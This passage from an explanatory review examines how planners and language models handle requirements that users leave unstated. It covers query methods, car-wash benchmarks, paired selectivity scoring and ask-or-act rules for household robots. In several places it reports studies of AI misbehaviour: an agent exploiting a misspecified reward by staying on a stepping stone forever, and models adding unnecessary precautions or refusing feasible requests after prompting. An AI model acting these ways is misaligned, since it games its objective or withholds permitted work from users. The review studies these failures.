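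Both lists of candidates depend on the user having correctly worked out what an optimal robot would do in the world as they imagine it. The experts in Booth and colleagues' experiment often failed at this, even in a small grid they understood.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how harmful a small mistake of this kind can be. Their example has an everyday state with no reward, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a prize with a large reward M. After each prize, the agent returns to the everyday state and stays there for a long time. Suppose someone gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20 because it leads to the prize. If M is large enough and the wait is long enough, the best policy under this reward is to stay on the stepping stone forever. That policy earns −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible average.

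If a robot applied the rules for finding candidates to this reward, it would list the stepping stone as possibly required and the prize as possibly forbidden, nearly the opposite of what the user wants. It could satisfy both candidate requirements by staying on the stepping stone, so it would have no conflict to ask about. Marklund and colleagues also show that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices produces this error, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later.

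In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan extend their method to noisily rational users. The probability that such a user has a given policy in mind is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the policy's value and β measures the user's reliability, as it does for suggested plans. A state is now possibly required if at least one sufficiently likely policy visits it, and possibly forbidden if at least one such policy avoids it. This could put the prize back on the list of required states.

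The drawback is that the robot has to ask more questions. In the house, with β = 1, the user is only about 2.2 times as likely to have the hall in mind as the living room. If the robot counts both policies as likely enough, the hall, living room and dining room might each be required or forbidden. No policy can satisfy both possibilities, so the robot has to ask about all three rooms.

### Results on five grid domains

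Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the simpler version on five kinds of grid, each in four sizes. In every problem, the simulated user wanted the robot to reach a goal square and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and had a slightly wrong model of the grid. A program correctly answered the method's questions. They compared the method with a modified version of inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as a clue to the real one. The modified version asked no questions. It gave possibly required states a high reward and possibly forbidden ones a negative reward, and then maximised the total.

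| Domain | The user's mistake | Average queries, smallest to largest grid | Expectations broken by the modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a movable walkway | 2.2 (4×4) to 14.3 (11×11) | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Is wrong about the obstacles | 2.4 (4×4) to 11.8 (11×11) | 1.4 to 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | Thinks the robot can't use certain doors | 1.4 (5×5) to 4.4 (12×12) | 1.4 to 1.0 |
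| Puddle | Is wrong about where the terrain changes | 3.0 (5×5) to 2.4 (11×11) | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Maze | Is wrong about which paths are open | 1.7 (3×3) to 7.5 (9×9) | 1.0 to 1.4 |

Even the highest average, 14.3 queries, is a small fraction of the 121 squares in that grid. The method averaged under four minutes in the slowest case. *Minimax-regret querying*, which chooses questions to limit the worst possible loss, did not solve any problem within 30 minutes. It had to calculate a set of policies that grows exponentially.

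The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative. Only one of the two robots could ask questions, and the researchers used a fixed rule in place of the original method's main step, which estimates how likely each possible reward function is. The results suggest that a robot shouldn't treat every candidate as a real wish and trade them off against one another, but they don't show how well the original method would have performed.

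Mechergui and Sreedharan report no count of broken expectations for their own method, because they rely on a proof that it never breaks any. The proof needs a working constraint for required states, so it applies only if the software used a positive threshold. The number of trials is also unclear. They describe five random versions of each grid, but 12 of the 20 average query counts can't be the average of five whole numbers.

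The tests also omit the cases where the theory is most needed. Each user had one goal square and some forbidden ones, and the rewards depended only on the state. In such problems, a single reward function always works in both models if the expectations are achievable in both. A patrol with two required corridors would have been a harder test.

### Steps that are unavoidable in the user's model

Expectation alignment requires an exact copy of the user's model, whereas the method from Tulli and colleagues requires only a set of possible models, which could in principle include every model with the right states and actions. Their method also needs no reward function beyond the goal. The robot looks for bottleneck states, like the city centre in the tourist's model, and treats them as possible subgoals.

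To find the bottlenecks, the robot first splits each action with several possible outcomes into separate actions, each with one certain outcome. This leaves every possible route in place, so the bottlenecks stay the same. It also reduces even an infinite set of models to a finite one, because models that differ only in how likely the possible outcomes are become identical.

The robot then tests states one at a time, giving the tested state a penalty and the goal a smaller reward. If some route to the goal avoids the state, the best policy takes it and has a positive value. If every route passes through the state, making it a bottleneck, the penalty outweighs the reward, so the best policy avoids both and has a value of 0. The robot repeats this test in each possible user model and collects all the bottlenecks in one list of candidates.

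Next, the robot works out which candidates it can visit together on the way to the goal. Its policy has to pass through all of them on every route that reaches the goal, whatever happens by chance. This is stricter than expectation alignment, where any chance of a visit is enough. The robot also has to track which candidates it has visited, which multiplies the number of states. With 64 states and 12 candidates, it has to plan over 64 × 2¹² = 262,144 combinations.

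Bottlenecks cover only part of what users leave unsaid. They include things the user believes will happen anyway, but not things to avoid or things that are merely likely.

Looking for bottleneck states can also miss a requirement that the user thinks inevitable. In the two-jar kitchen, a user who believes that both jars hold fresh leaves expects fresh tea from every plan. But one plan ends with the robot's arm lowered and the other with it raised, so the plans share no state after the start, and the robot finds no bottleneck to ask about. The robot could avoid this by testing individual fluents, such as `fresh-leaves-used`, instead of whole states. Expectation alignment catches the problem because no policy in this user's model leads to stale tea. That outcome is therefore possibly forbidden, and the robot has to ask before it can brew the stale leaves.

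### Choosing the fewest questions

If the robot can visit all the candidates, it does so without asking. Otherwise it plans its questions with a second Markov decision process. Each state records which candidates the user has confirmed or rejected, and each action asks about one more. Every question carries a large penalty, so an optimal policy asks the fewest questions on average. The robot stops asking when it can visit all the confirmed and unsettled candidates together, or when it can't visit all the confirmed ones, which makes the task impossible. With 12 candidates, each confirmed, rejected or unsettled, the process has 3¹² = 531,441 states.

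Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot can reduce the number of questions by first asking about the candidates it can't visit under any policy. If the user wants one of these, the task is impossible and the robot can stop asking. If not, the robot has ruled out candidates it would probably have had to ask about later.

Suppose a user expects an errand to pass three places. Roadworks have closed the first, and the robot's battery lets it visit either of the other two but not both. If the user is equally likely to answer yes or no to each question, asking about the closed place first takes 1.75 questions on average, and asking about one of the others first takes 2.25.

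In the preprint, Tulli and colleagues assume these equal odds, and the theorem depends on them. Suppose the user has a 90% chance of wanting each of the two open places and a 10% chance of wanting the closed one. Asking about the closed place first then takes 2.71 questions on average, while asking about the open places first takes 2.09. The user will probably want both open places, which makes the task impossible whether or not they want the closed one. The published definition of the best question allows these probabilities to differ, so the rule should be stated with the assumption of equal odds.

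### Results on small grids and with 54 people

Tulli and colleagues compared their strategy with asking about every bottleneck. The results below come from 20 possible user models, with obstacles on 10% of the squares in the two smaller grids. Each cell gives the average number of questions for their strategy, then the number for asking about every bottleneck.

| Domain | 4×4 grid | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid |
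|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2.6 / 3.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Four Rooms | 2.0 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Puddle | 3.3 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 11.6 |
| Rocks | 2.5 / 4.8 | 4.1 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 11.6 |

They report that the strategy reduced the number of questions by 22% to 41% on the 4×4 grids, excluding Four Rooms. For Four Rooms, they list a reduction of 0%, even though the averages fall from 3.7 to 2.0. On the 8×8 grids, the strategy reduced questions by about 72% in three domains and by none in Four Rooms, which had few bottlenecks.

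The size of the largest saving is uncertain. For the 8×8 maze, the paper lists an average of 5.8 bottlenecks in the user's models, exactly half of the 11.6 questions the exhaustive robot asked. If 5.8 is the full number of candidates, asking about each once would take 5.8 questions, and the saving would be 45%. But 5.8 may instead be the average for a single model, with more candidates across all 20 models. Each set-up also had only three runs.

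Computing time grew quickly with grid size. Choosing the questions took two to three seconds on the small grids, but working out which candidates the robot can reach took more than five minutes on a grid of 64 squares, using a server with 64 processor cores. Starting with the unreachable candidates made the search only about 5% faster in the maze and no faster in Four Rooms. Household tasks would take far longer to compute, since even 20 fluents allow more than a million conceivable states. Mechergui and Sreedharan solve linear programs for each state separately, so their method's computing time grows in the same way.

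The version of the paper published in March 2026 adds a study with people. Tulli and colleagues asked 54 participants to compare two robots in one of two scenarios. In one, a tour guide takes the participant to a museum, and the participant believes the trip has to pass the port. In the other, an office robot makes coffee, and the participant expects dark roast because they believe the robot can't reach the light roast. One robot asked about everything, which took 22 questions in the tour and five in the office. The other asked one question, about the critical bottleneck. Participants then watched videos of both robots doing the task and said which one they would buy.

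Overall, 37 of the 54 participants (68.5%) chose the robot that asked one question. The preference was statistically significant for the tour (20 of 28) but not for the office (17 of 26). This is good evidence that people dislike being asked 22 questions. It is weaker evidence that the method finds out what people want, because the researchers gave participants their beliefs and wishes as part of the scenario. The study also didn't include a robot that asked nothing, so it doesn't show how much people would value the one question.

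The participants' answers raise doubts about the simulated users, who always answer correctly. Only 68.1% of the responses matched what the robot should do for the best result, and at least 96% of those about loading the coffee beans did not. Tulli and colleagues take the errors as a sign that participants and robot had different models of the task. Some of these responses may still have been honest statements of what a participant wanted. But if a "no" came from a misunderstanding, the robot would permanently drop the candidate, as in the method for suggested plans. In their more recent work with language models, Sikes and Sreedharan again simulated the user because they considered experiments with a person too expensive.

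## Whether language models notice unstated requirements unprompted

A classical planner uses only the facts and actions that a modeller has given it. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text, including some about stale tea, so a robot that planned with one might choose the good leaves without being told to. Researchers have tested this sort of common sense with everyday questions and simulated tasks. The results depend heavily on the model, the wording and the scoring method.

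### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger test that the software company Opper ran the same month. When Opper asked each model once, 42 of the 53 said "walk". When it asked each model ten times, only five said "drive" every time, and 33 never said it. Some people get the question wrong too. Of 10,000 who chose between the same two answers, 71.5% chose driving.

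A model could give the right answer for the wrong reason. Perplexity's Sonar model at first recommended driving to the car wash, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In ten further runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash but still recommended walking.

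Stale tea meets the stated goal, but walking to the car wash doesn't, because the car stays dirty. In a planner's model, having the car at the car wash would be a precondition of washing it, so a correct planner would drive however short the trip was. The car wash question therefore tests whether a language model applies a fact that holds for everyone. The tea robot also has to predict which tea its user would prefer when several kinds would meet the stated goal, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

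### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied the failure more systematically. They began with seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they calculated the log-odds of walking (the log probability of "walk" minus that of "drive"), which is positive when "walk" is more probable. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

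In all seven models, the log-odds curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but lay 2.0 to 10.1 lower on average. If the need to bring the car governed the decision, the car wash curve would be flat and below zero at every distance, which was not the case for any model.

| Model | Log-odds of walking 10 m for coffee | Log-odds of walking 10 m to the car wash | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
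|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

The need to bring the car shifted Qwen3-4B strongly toward driving, but the model favoured short walks so much that it still recommended walking. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving at every distance, mostly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. In planning terms, the models treated a hard requirement like a soft goal. Leaving the car behind counted against walking, but for six of the seven models a short enough distance outweighed it.

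GPT-OSS-120B's success also depended on how it was measured. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of the two words before the model generated any text. When Opper prompted the same model for an answer with its reasoning, its answer was "drive" in one of ten attempts.

### Nearness and missing objects

To see how widely the problem occurs, Li and colleagues assembled 500 prompts that combine four kinds of misleading cue with five kinds of unstated requirement. For example, a nearby pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription, or the cheapest copy shop may be unable to certify a document. In 142 of them, the requirement applies and contradicts the cue. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 from March 2026, answered these 142 prompts correctly 84.2% of the time on average.

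Models were least accurate when the cue was nearness, at 74.0%, compared with 83.3% to 91.2% when it was speed, low cost or a suitable-sounding name. They most often missed the requirement in the car wash question, that some object be present at the destination. They met it 61.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for requirements such as a shop being open or offering the right service. In 19 scenarios that each had three versions with cues of different strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

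The distance to a jar of tea is a cue of the same kind. A language model that gave nearness too much weight could choose the same jar as a cost-minimising planner, even without being told to minimise anything.

These scores could still be misleading, because a model that always chose the more laborious option would get all 142 prompts right. When Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the requirement no longer applied, average accuracy was only 73.9%. But the rewriting had also changed many other details, so they built a stricter test.

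### Scoring requests in pairs

The stricter test consists of 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which one person can easily carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the right action in both.

Let p₁ be the probability that a model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies. Let p₀ be the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement is absent. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

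S = p₁ − p₀.

A model that recommends driving to every car wash, even to buy a gift card there, has p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 1, so its selectivity is 0, the same as for a model that always recommends walking. For the tea robot, a suitable pair might be a request for tea to drink and a request for tea to stain a sheet of paper. A robot that raised its arm and fetched the fresh jar both times would serve good tea, but it wouldn't be responding to what the tea was for.

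Li and colleagues collected the following results in July 2026.

| Model | p₁, requirement applies | p₀, requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| *Human raters* | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
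| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

The human score is somewhat inflated, because the test pairs were selected using the same ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is also far smaller than the uncertainty in its score.

Every model acted on requirements that didn't apply more often than it missed ones that did. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the requirement applied, but it took an unnecessary precaution 18% of the time when it didn't, so it ranked fourth. Most of the missed requirements were again about an object being present. Across all ten models, p₁ was 0.73 for these requirements and at least 0.92 for every other kind. GPT-5.4 got the object-presence requirements right only 47% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none, so by July 2026 at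 least two models had no trouble with problems like the car wash one when choosing between only two actions.

Selectivity weights both kinds of error equally, but a user may not. Fetching fresh leaves to stain paper wastes a few steps, whereas overlooking a milk allergy could put someone in hospital. DeepSeek R1 has a higher selectivity than Claude Opus 4.6 but missed some real requirements, so a household could sensibly prefer Claude Opus 4.6. Still, unlike a test made up only of real requirements, paired scoring shows how much of a model's success comes from general caution.

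### Pointing out a problem and carrying on

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models object to requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car with petrol. Its 1,145 prompts surround the impossible step with prices, times and distances that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, did best of the 12 models tested, but it identified the problem and declined to go along with it in only 54.8% of cases. Eight of the others did so in less than 30%.

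These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote prompts to make leading models fail and kept the prompts that worked. The kinds of failure are more informative. Many responses pointed out the problem early and then produced the requested plan anyway.

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a problem. This figure is too high because their calculation omits responses in which the model recognised the problem and refused. Judging by their other results, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem early in 71% of its responses and went on to comply in 62% of those. The corresponding compliance rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20%.

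They then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the impossible step on its own. More than 90% of these cases now ended in a correct refusal. They conclude that misleading details suppress knowledge the models have. That is a fair description of these cases, but in all of them the models had already shown that knowledge by mentioning the problem. The experiment doesn't show what was missing when a model never raised an objection.

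### Why most prompt fixes fail in pairs

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, better instructions might help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) changed the distance in the car wash question to 100 metres and put it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under several sets of instructions, 20 times each.

| Instructions | "Drive" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
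| The same, plus facts about the user, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| Act as an adviser and state the situation, task, action and result in order | 17 of 20 |
| The same, plus the facts about the user | 19 of 20 |

Making the model write down the task helped far more than telling it where the car was. In the fourth row, the model had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones.

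The improvement didn't carry over to a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, tested the instructions from the fourth row on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which said "drive" in all 100 runs. Jo then tested the same four steps inside two versions of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product. The model said "drive" in none of 20 runs with one version and 6 of 20 with the other. Jo's explanation is that other lines in the prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it reasoned. One response began with "Walk", then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

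Both studies used a single question to which the right answer is always "drive". An instruction that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they tested three prompts that told models to check whether a request was feasible. The models refused impossible requests much more often, but the test included no feasible requests, so it couldn't show whether the models had started refusing those too.

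Li and colleagues tested three instructions on both halves of their pairs. They told four models to think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, or break the goal down into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically significant gain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal, which is close to what Jo's instructions did, raised its selectivity by 0.041.

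Another instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then did almost exactly as well as before when the requirement applied, but it far more often applied requirements that were absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A test without the second half of each pair, where the requirement is absent, would have missed this harm.

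Some of the four models had almost no room to improve on real requirements. GPT-5.4 had room because it missed about half of those that involved an object being present, but each of the three main instructions raised its p₁ by only 0.004. The second instruction, to list the necessary conditions, also raised its p₀ by 0.049.

The evidence against prompting isn't entirely consistent. On the earlier 500 prompts, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both when the requirement applied and when it didn't. Li and colleagues can't tell which difference between the two tests explains the conflicting results. For Llama 4 Scout, the same instruction raised the overall share from 51.2% to 57.8% but lowered the share on prompts where the requirement applied from 66.9% to 57.0%.

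Grading can also distort the results. Li and colleagues gave a language-model judge a note describing the hidden requirement and asked it to grade answers to both halves of each pair. In the half where the requirement no longer applied, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### Phone settings that nobody mentioned

*Implicit Intelligence*, the February 2026 test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, comes closer to the tea problem, because an agent can do what the user asked and still disappoint them. It has 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods takes two actions, but the phone is playing in stereo with the balance heavily skewed to one side, so each listener would hear only part of the sound. The agent has to check the audio settings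 to discover this. It also has to restart the podcast, which stops when the agent switches to mono.

An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion, stated or not. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, and the smallest model, Gemma 3n E4B, passed 4.9%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Extra thinking time added at most 1.5 percentage points.

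GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Most scenarios have three to five criteria, so if failures had been independent, the model would have passed about 20% to 38% of scenarios. Its actual pass rate was higher, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in the harder scenarios.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately made the test hard. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one other met every criterion, so the 48.3% doesn't mean that a phone assistant would fail half of ordinary requests. Agents also couldn't ask the user anything, though asking would be the most natural response to some of the scenarios.

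The researchers examined 156 attempts in which the agent met only some of the criteria, although it could have found the information it needed. One common cause was that the agent acted on the information it had at the start and never checked the calendar, the connected devices or the existing settings. Common sense is of limited use to an agent that doesn't check. A robot could have learned that people dislike stale tea and still serve it if it took the first jar it saw without checking how old the leaves were.

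### Robots that plan from images

Sinha and colleagues divide misalignment in household robots by where it arises. In *reasoning misalignment*, the plan breaks a norm, as when a robot plans to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. In *action misalignment*, the plan is sound but the robot carries it out badly, as when the robot crushed the bag of chips. In *reasoning–action misalignment*, the robot's reasoning and behaviour don't match, or it does the right thing for the wrong reason.

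When a planner has no information about leaf quality and serves stale tea, that is reasoning misalignment. If a robot explained that the user would want fresh leaves and then took the stale jar, that would be reasoning–action misalignment. The reply that began with "Walk" is a text version of the same failure, and Sonar's argument about calories is a text version of getting the right result for the wrong reason. Sinha and colleagues don't measure how often each kind occurs, but they argue that nobody could list all the common-sense requirements in advance. For instance, someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia.

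In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten vision-language models, which take images and text as input, 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. Each scene comes with the robot's current task and a list of possible next actions. In one, the robot is clearing out a storage area, and the owner has stopped to look through a box of mementos. Carrying on would serve the stated goal, but the owner might not want the box to go yet. When the models chose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

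The researchers then told the models which value to put first. If the model's usual choice already served that value, it picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. If its usual choice served a different value, it succeeded only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Some of these failures occurred because the model couldn't tell which action served which value. But even when it could, it succeeded in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases.

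This result is worrying for unstated requirements because the models here had an explicit instruction. It may not apply to larger models, since eight of the ten have between two and eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Han and colleagues also trained one of the smallest models on part of the data, which raised its success rate in conflicting cases from 18% to 78% on scenes it hadn't seen. But those scenes came from the same generator as the training data, and on a separate text-only test of following values, the model's score rose only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

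### Does common sense dissolve the problem?

An optimist could accept all of these failures and still expect a language model to choose the right tea by common sense. Nearly all tea drinkers prefer fresh leaves, so the model doesn't need to know anything about the particular user to choose the right jar. Four of the ten models in the paired test respected at least 99% of real requirements. Some progress was also quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never solved the car wash question without help, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved it in all ten of Opper's runs. The question's fame may have helped models trained later, but this matters less for the 100 pairs, which were new. All the scores in the paired test date from July 2026 or earlier, and later models may well do better.

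The usual reply is that a model can know a preference without acting on it, and the experiments support this for the models tested. GLM-5.1 complied with most of the requests it had recognised as impossible, and the robot planners often chose the wrong action even when they could tell which value it served. However, Claude Opus 4.7 complied far less often than GLM-5.1, and modest training closed most of the gap between knowing and acting for one robot planner in familiar kinds of scene. The gap looks more like a fault that developers can reduce than a permanent limit.

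A stronger objection is that common sense describes what people usually want. A household might be saving its fresh tea leaves for guests when it asks for a pot of tea to stain some paper. A robot that always follows the typical preference would use the fresh leaves. Similarly, the tourist on the way to the museum might want to see the city centre, or might have sore feet and prefer the metro. A model can't learn which is true of this tourist by reading more text. A model that is very confident about typical tourists could even do worse than one that is unsure, because it would not check.

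None of these tests covers that situation directly. The 100 pairs mostly test what is feasible, where the right answer is the same for every user. In the phone scenarios, an agent can fulfil the request and still disappoint the user, but there are no matching versions without the extra requirement. A direct test would offer the robot two ways to make the tea, change only a detail about the user or the purpose, and check whether the robot's choice of jar changed as well.

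Language models could still help a planner that doesn't rely on them for the final decision. A language model could easily rank the water in the tea as more important to the user than the empty kettle, which Mechergui and Sreedharan's formula for suggested plans can't do. It could also suggest fluents that the modeller left out, such as `fresh-leaves-used`. If some of its suggested requirements didn't apply, as the paired test indicates would happen, the user would only have to answer a few unnecessary questions.

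## Asking the user and learning from past choices

Unnecessary questions interrupt the user, so a robot that can ask needs a rule for when to do so, based on how unsure it is. It can also look for evidence without interrupting the user, such as what they chose last week or how they keep their kitchen.

### When a question is worth its cost

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, a study of when a robot should act, ask or refuse, gives the condition for a single question. If asking costs q, the robot should ask when

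q + expected loss after the answer < expected loss of the best guess.

Asking is worthwhile for the tea robot on some days and not on others. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to the user needing fresh leaves. Serving that user stale tea costs 10, in the same units as the robot's actions, and a question costs 1. On an ordinary morning, the other 30% is the chance that the user would drink either tea, in which case fetching fresh leaves wastes 3, the difference in cost between the two plans in the two-jar kitchen. On the day before a party, the other 30% is the chance that the user is saving the fresh leaves for guests, in which case opening the jar costs 10.

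| Choice | Expected loss on an ordinary morning | Expected loss before the party |
|---|---|---|
| Brew the stale leaves | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Brew the fresh leaves | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Ask, then do what the user wants | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary morning, the robot should fetch the fresh leaves without asking, even though there is a 30% chance that nobody needs them. The robot is just as unsure before the party, but asking then saves 2.

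These figures assume that the user always answers correctly. In a study with people by Tulli and colleagues, only 68% of responses matched the best choice. If answers are no more reliable than that, a user who says no to fresh leaves before the party still has a 52% chance of needing them. Asking would then be useless, because the robot would open the fresh jar whatever the user said.

The condition also uses the robot's own estimate of the chances, which may be wrong. A robot that estimates only a 5% chance that the user needs fresh leaves expects to lose 0.5 on average by brewing stale ones, less than the penalty for asking, so it brews them without asking. If the true chance is 70%, it loses 7 on average. A planner that treats the stated goal as complete in effect sets the chance to zero, so it would never ask, however bad stale tea was.

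### Measuring doubt with a set of options

A language model assigns a probability to each word it could write next, and a robot can use these probabilities as a measure of confidence. They are often too high, so an option with a probability of 0.9 may be right far less than 90% of the time.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses *conformal prediction* to decide when a robot should ask for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a model's scores into a set of options and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The language model proposes several next actions and scores them like the options in a multiple-choice question. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks for help. For example, someone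 who says "place the bowl in the microwave" may mean the plastic bowl without saying so.

The robot sets the threshold from earlier requests with known right answers. Suppose it has 19, and the user accepts an error rate of 10%. For each request, the robot calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. It sorts the 19 results and takes the 18th smallest, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that result is 0.8, the robot will keep every action with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the stale jar 0.55 and the fresh one 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks the user. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it keeps only the stale jar and puts the leaves in the pot.

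The 90% guarantee is an average over requests like the 19 earlier ones. If one request in ten has an unstated requirement, the robot could get all of those wrong and the rest right, and still meet the guarantee. The earlier answers also have to record what people really wanted. If the person labelling them accepted any tea when the user wanted a particular kind, the procedure calibrates the robot to treat any tea as correct.

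### Kitchen requests that leave a choice open

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of written kitchen requests and tests KnowNo and four other methods on 800 examples from them. Both requests in a pair come with the same list of objects and differ in one detail. In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass mug, and the user asks for coffee in a ceramic mug in one request and in "a mug" in the other.

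The pairs fall into three groups according to what the robot needs to know. In 42%, the missing detail is a preference, as with the mugs, and the robot should always ask. In 42.5%, common sense is enough, as when the robot has to toast bread and should use the toaster. In the remaining 15.5%, the choice affects safety, as when the robot has to find a plate that can go in the microwave. The robot should seldom ask about common sense, but an obvious question is more forgivable when it concerns safety. Ivanova and colleagues justify this with Grice's maxims. People expect a robot to wash vegetables for a salad, so anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so. The tea leaves could belong to either of the first two groups, since nearly everyone prefers fresh ones but a particular household may be saving them.

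None of the methods did well. Most robots asked about almost everything or almost nothing, whether or not the request was ambiguous. The GPT models in particular scored their first choice much higher than the rest, so the set usually contained one action and the robot went ahead without asking. A useful method should at least keep more options for the ambiguous request than for the clear one, but none did so in more than 44% of pairs. (Ivanova and colleagues write that only one method exceeded 10%, but the scores they list for KnowNo go up to 40%.) Asking the model to label its choice "certain" or "uncertain" usually captured the intended action more often than the conformal methods did.

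KnowNo looked better on its own, simpler tasks. When Ivanova and colleagues reran it on those 300 tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 79% but asked for help on 80%. Only 170 of the tasks are ambiguous, so it must have asked about many clear ones too. All of these results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, which are several generations old.

Whether a robot should ask about the mug is also debatable. Derner reused AmbiK's preference pairs but left out those with interchangeable tableware, reasoning that a sensible assistant would pick one and act. The condition for asking supports this, because most people would mind the wrong mug less than the interruption.

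### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

Besides acting or asking, the robot can refuse, and it should do so if the request is impossible or dangerous. Derner therefore distinguishes four kinds of request and assigns a loss to each combination of kind of request and response.

| Response | Clear request | Ambiguous request | Infeasible request | Unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
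| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each kind of request and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that a request is clear and a 10% chance that it is ambiguous. Carrying out the request then has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for asking, so the robot acts. If the 10% is instead the chance that the request is unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for carrying it out and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. An operator can change the losses without retraining anything.

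To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to classify the request and once to give separate scores for how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is. A simple statistical model, which Derner fitted to 432 labelled household requests, combines these outputs into four probabilities.

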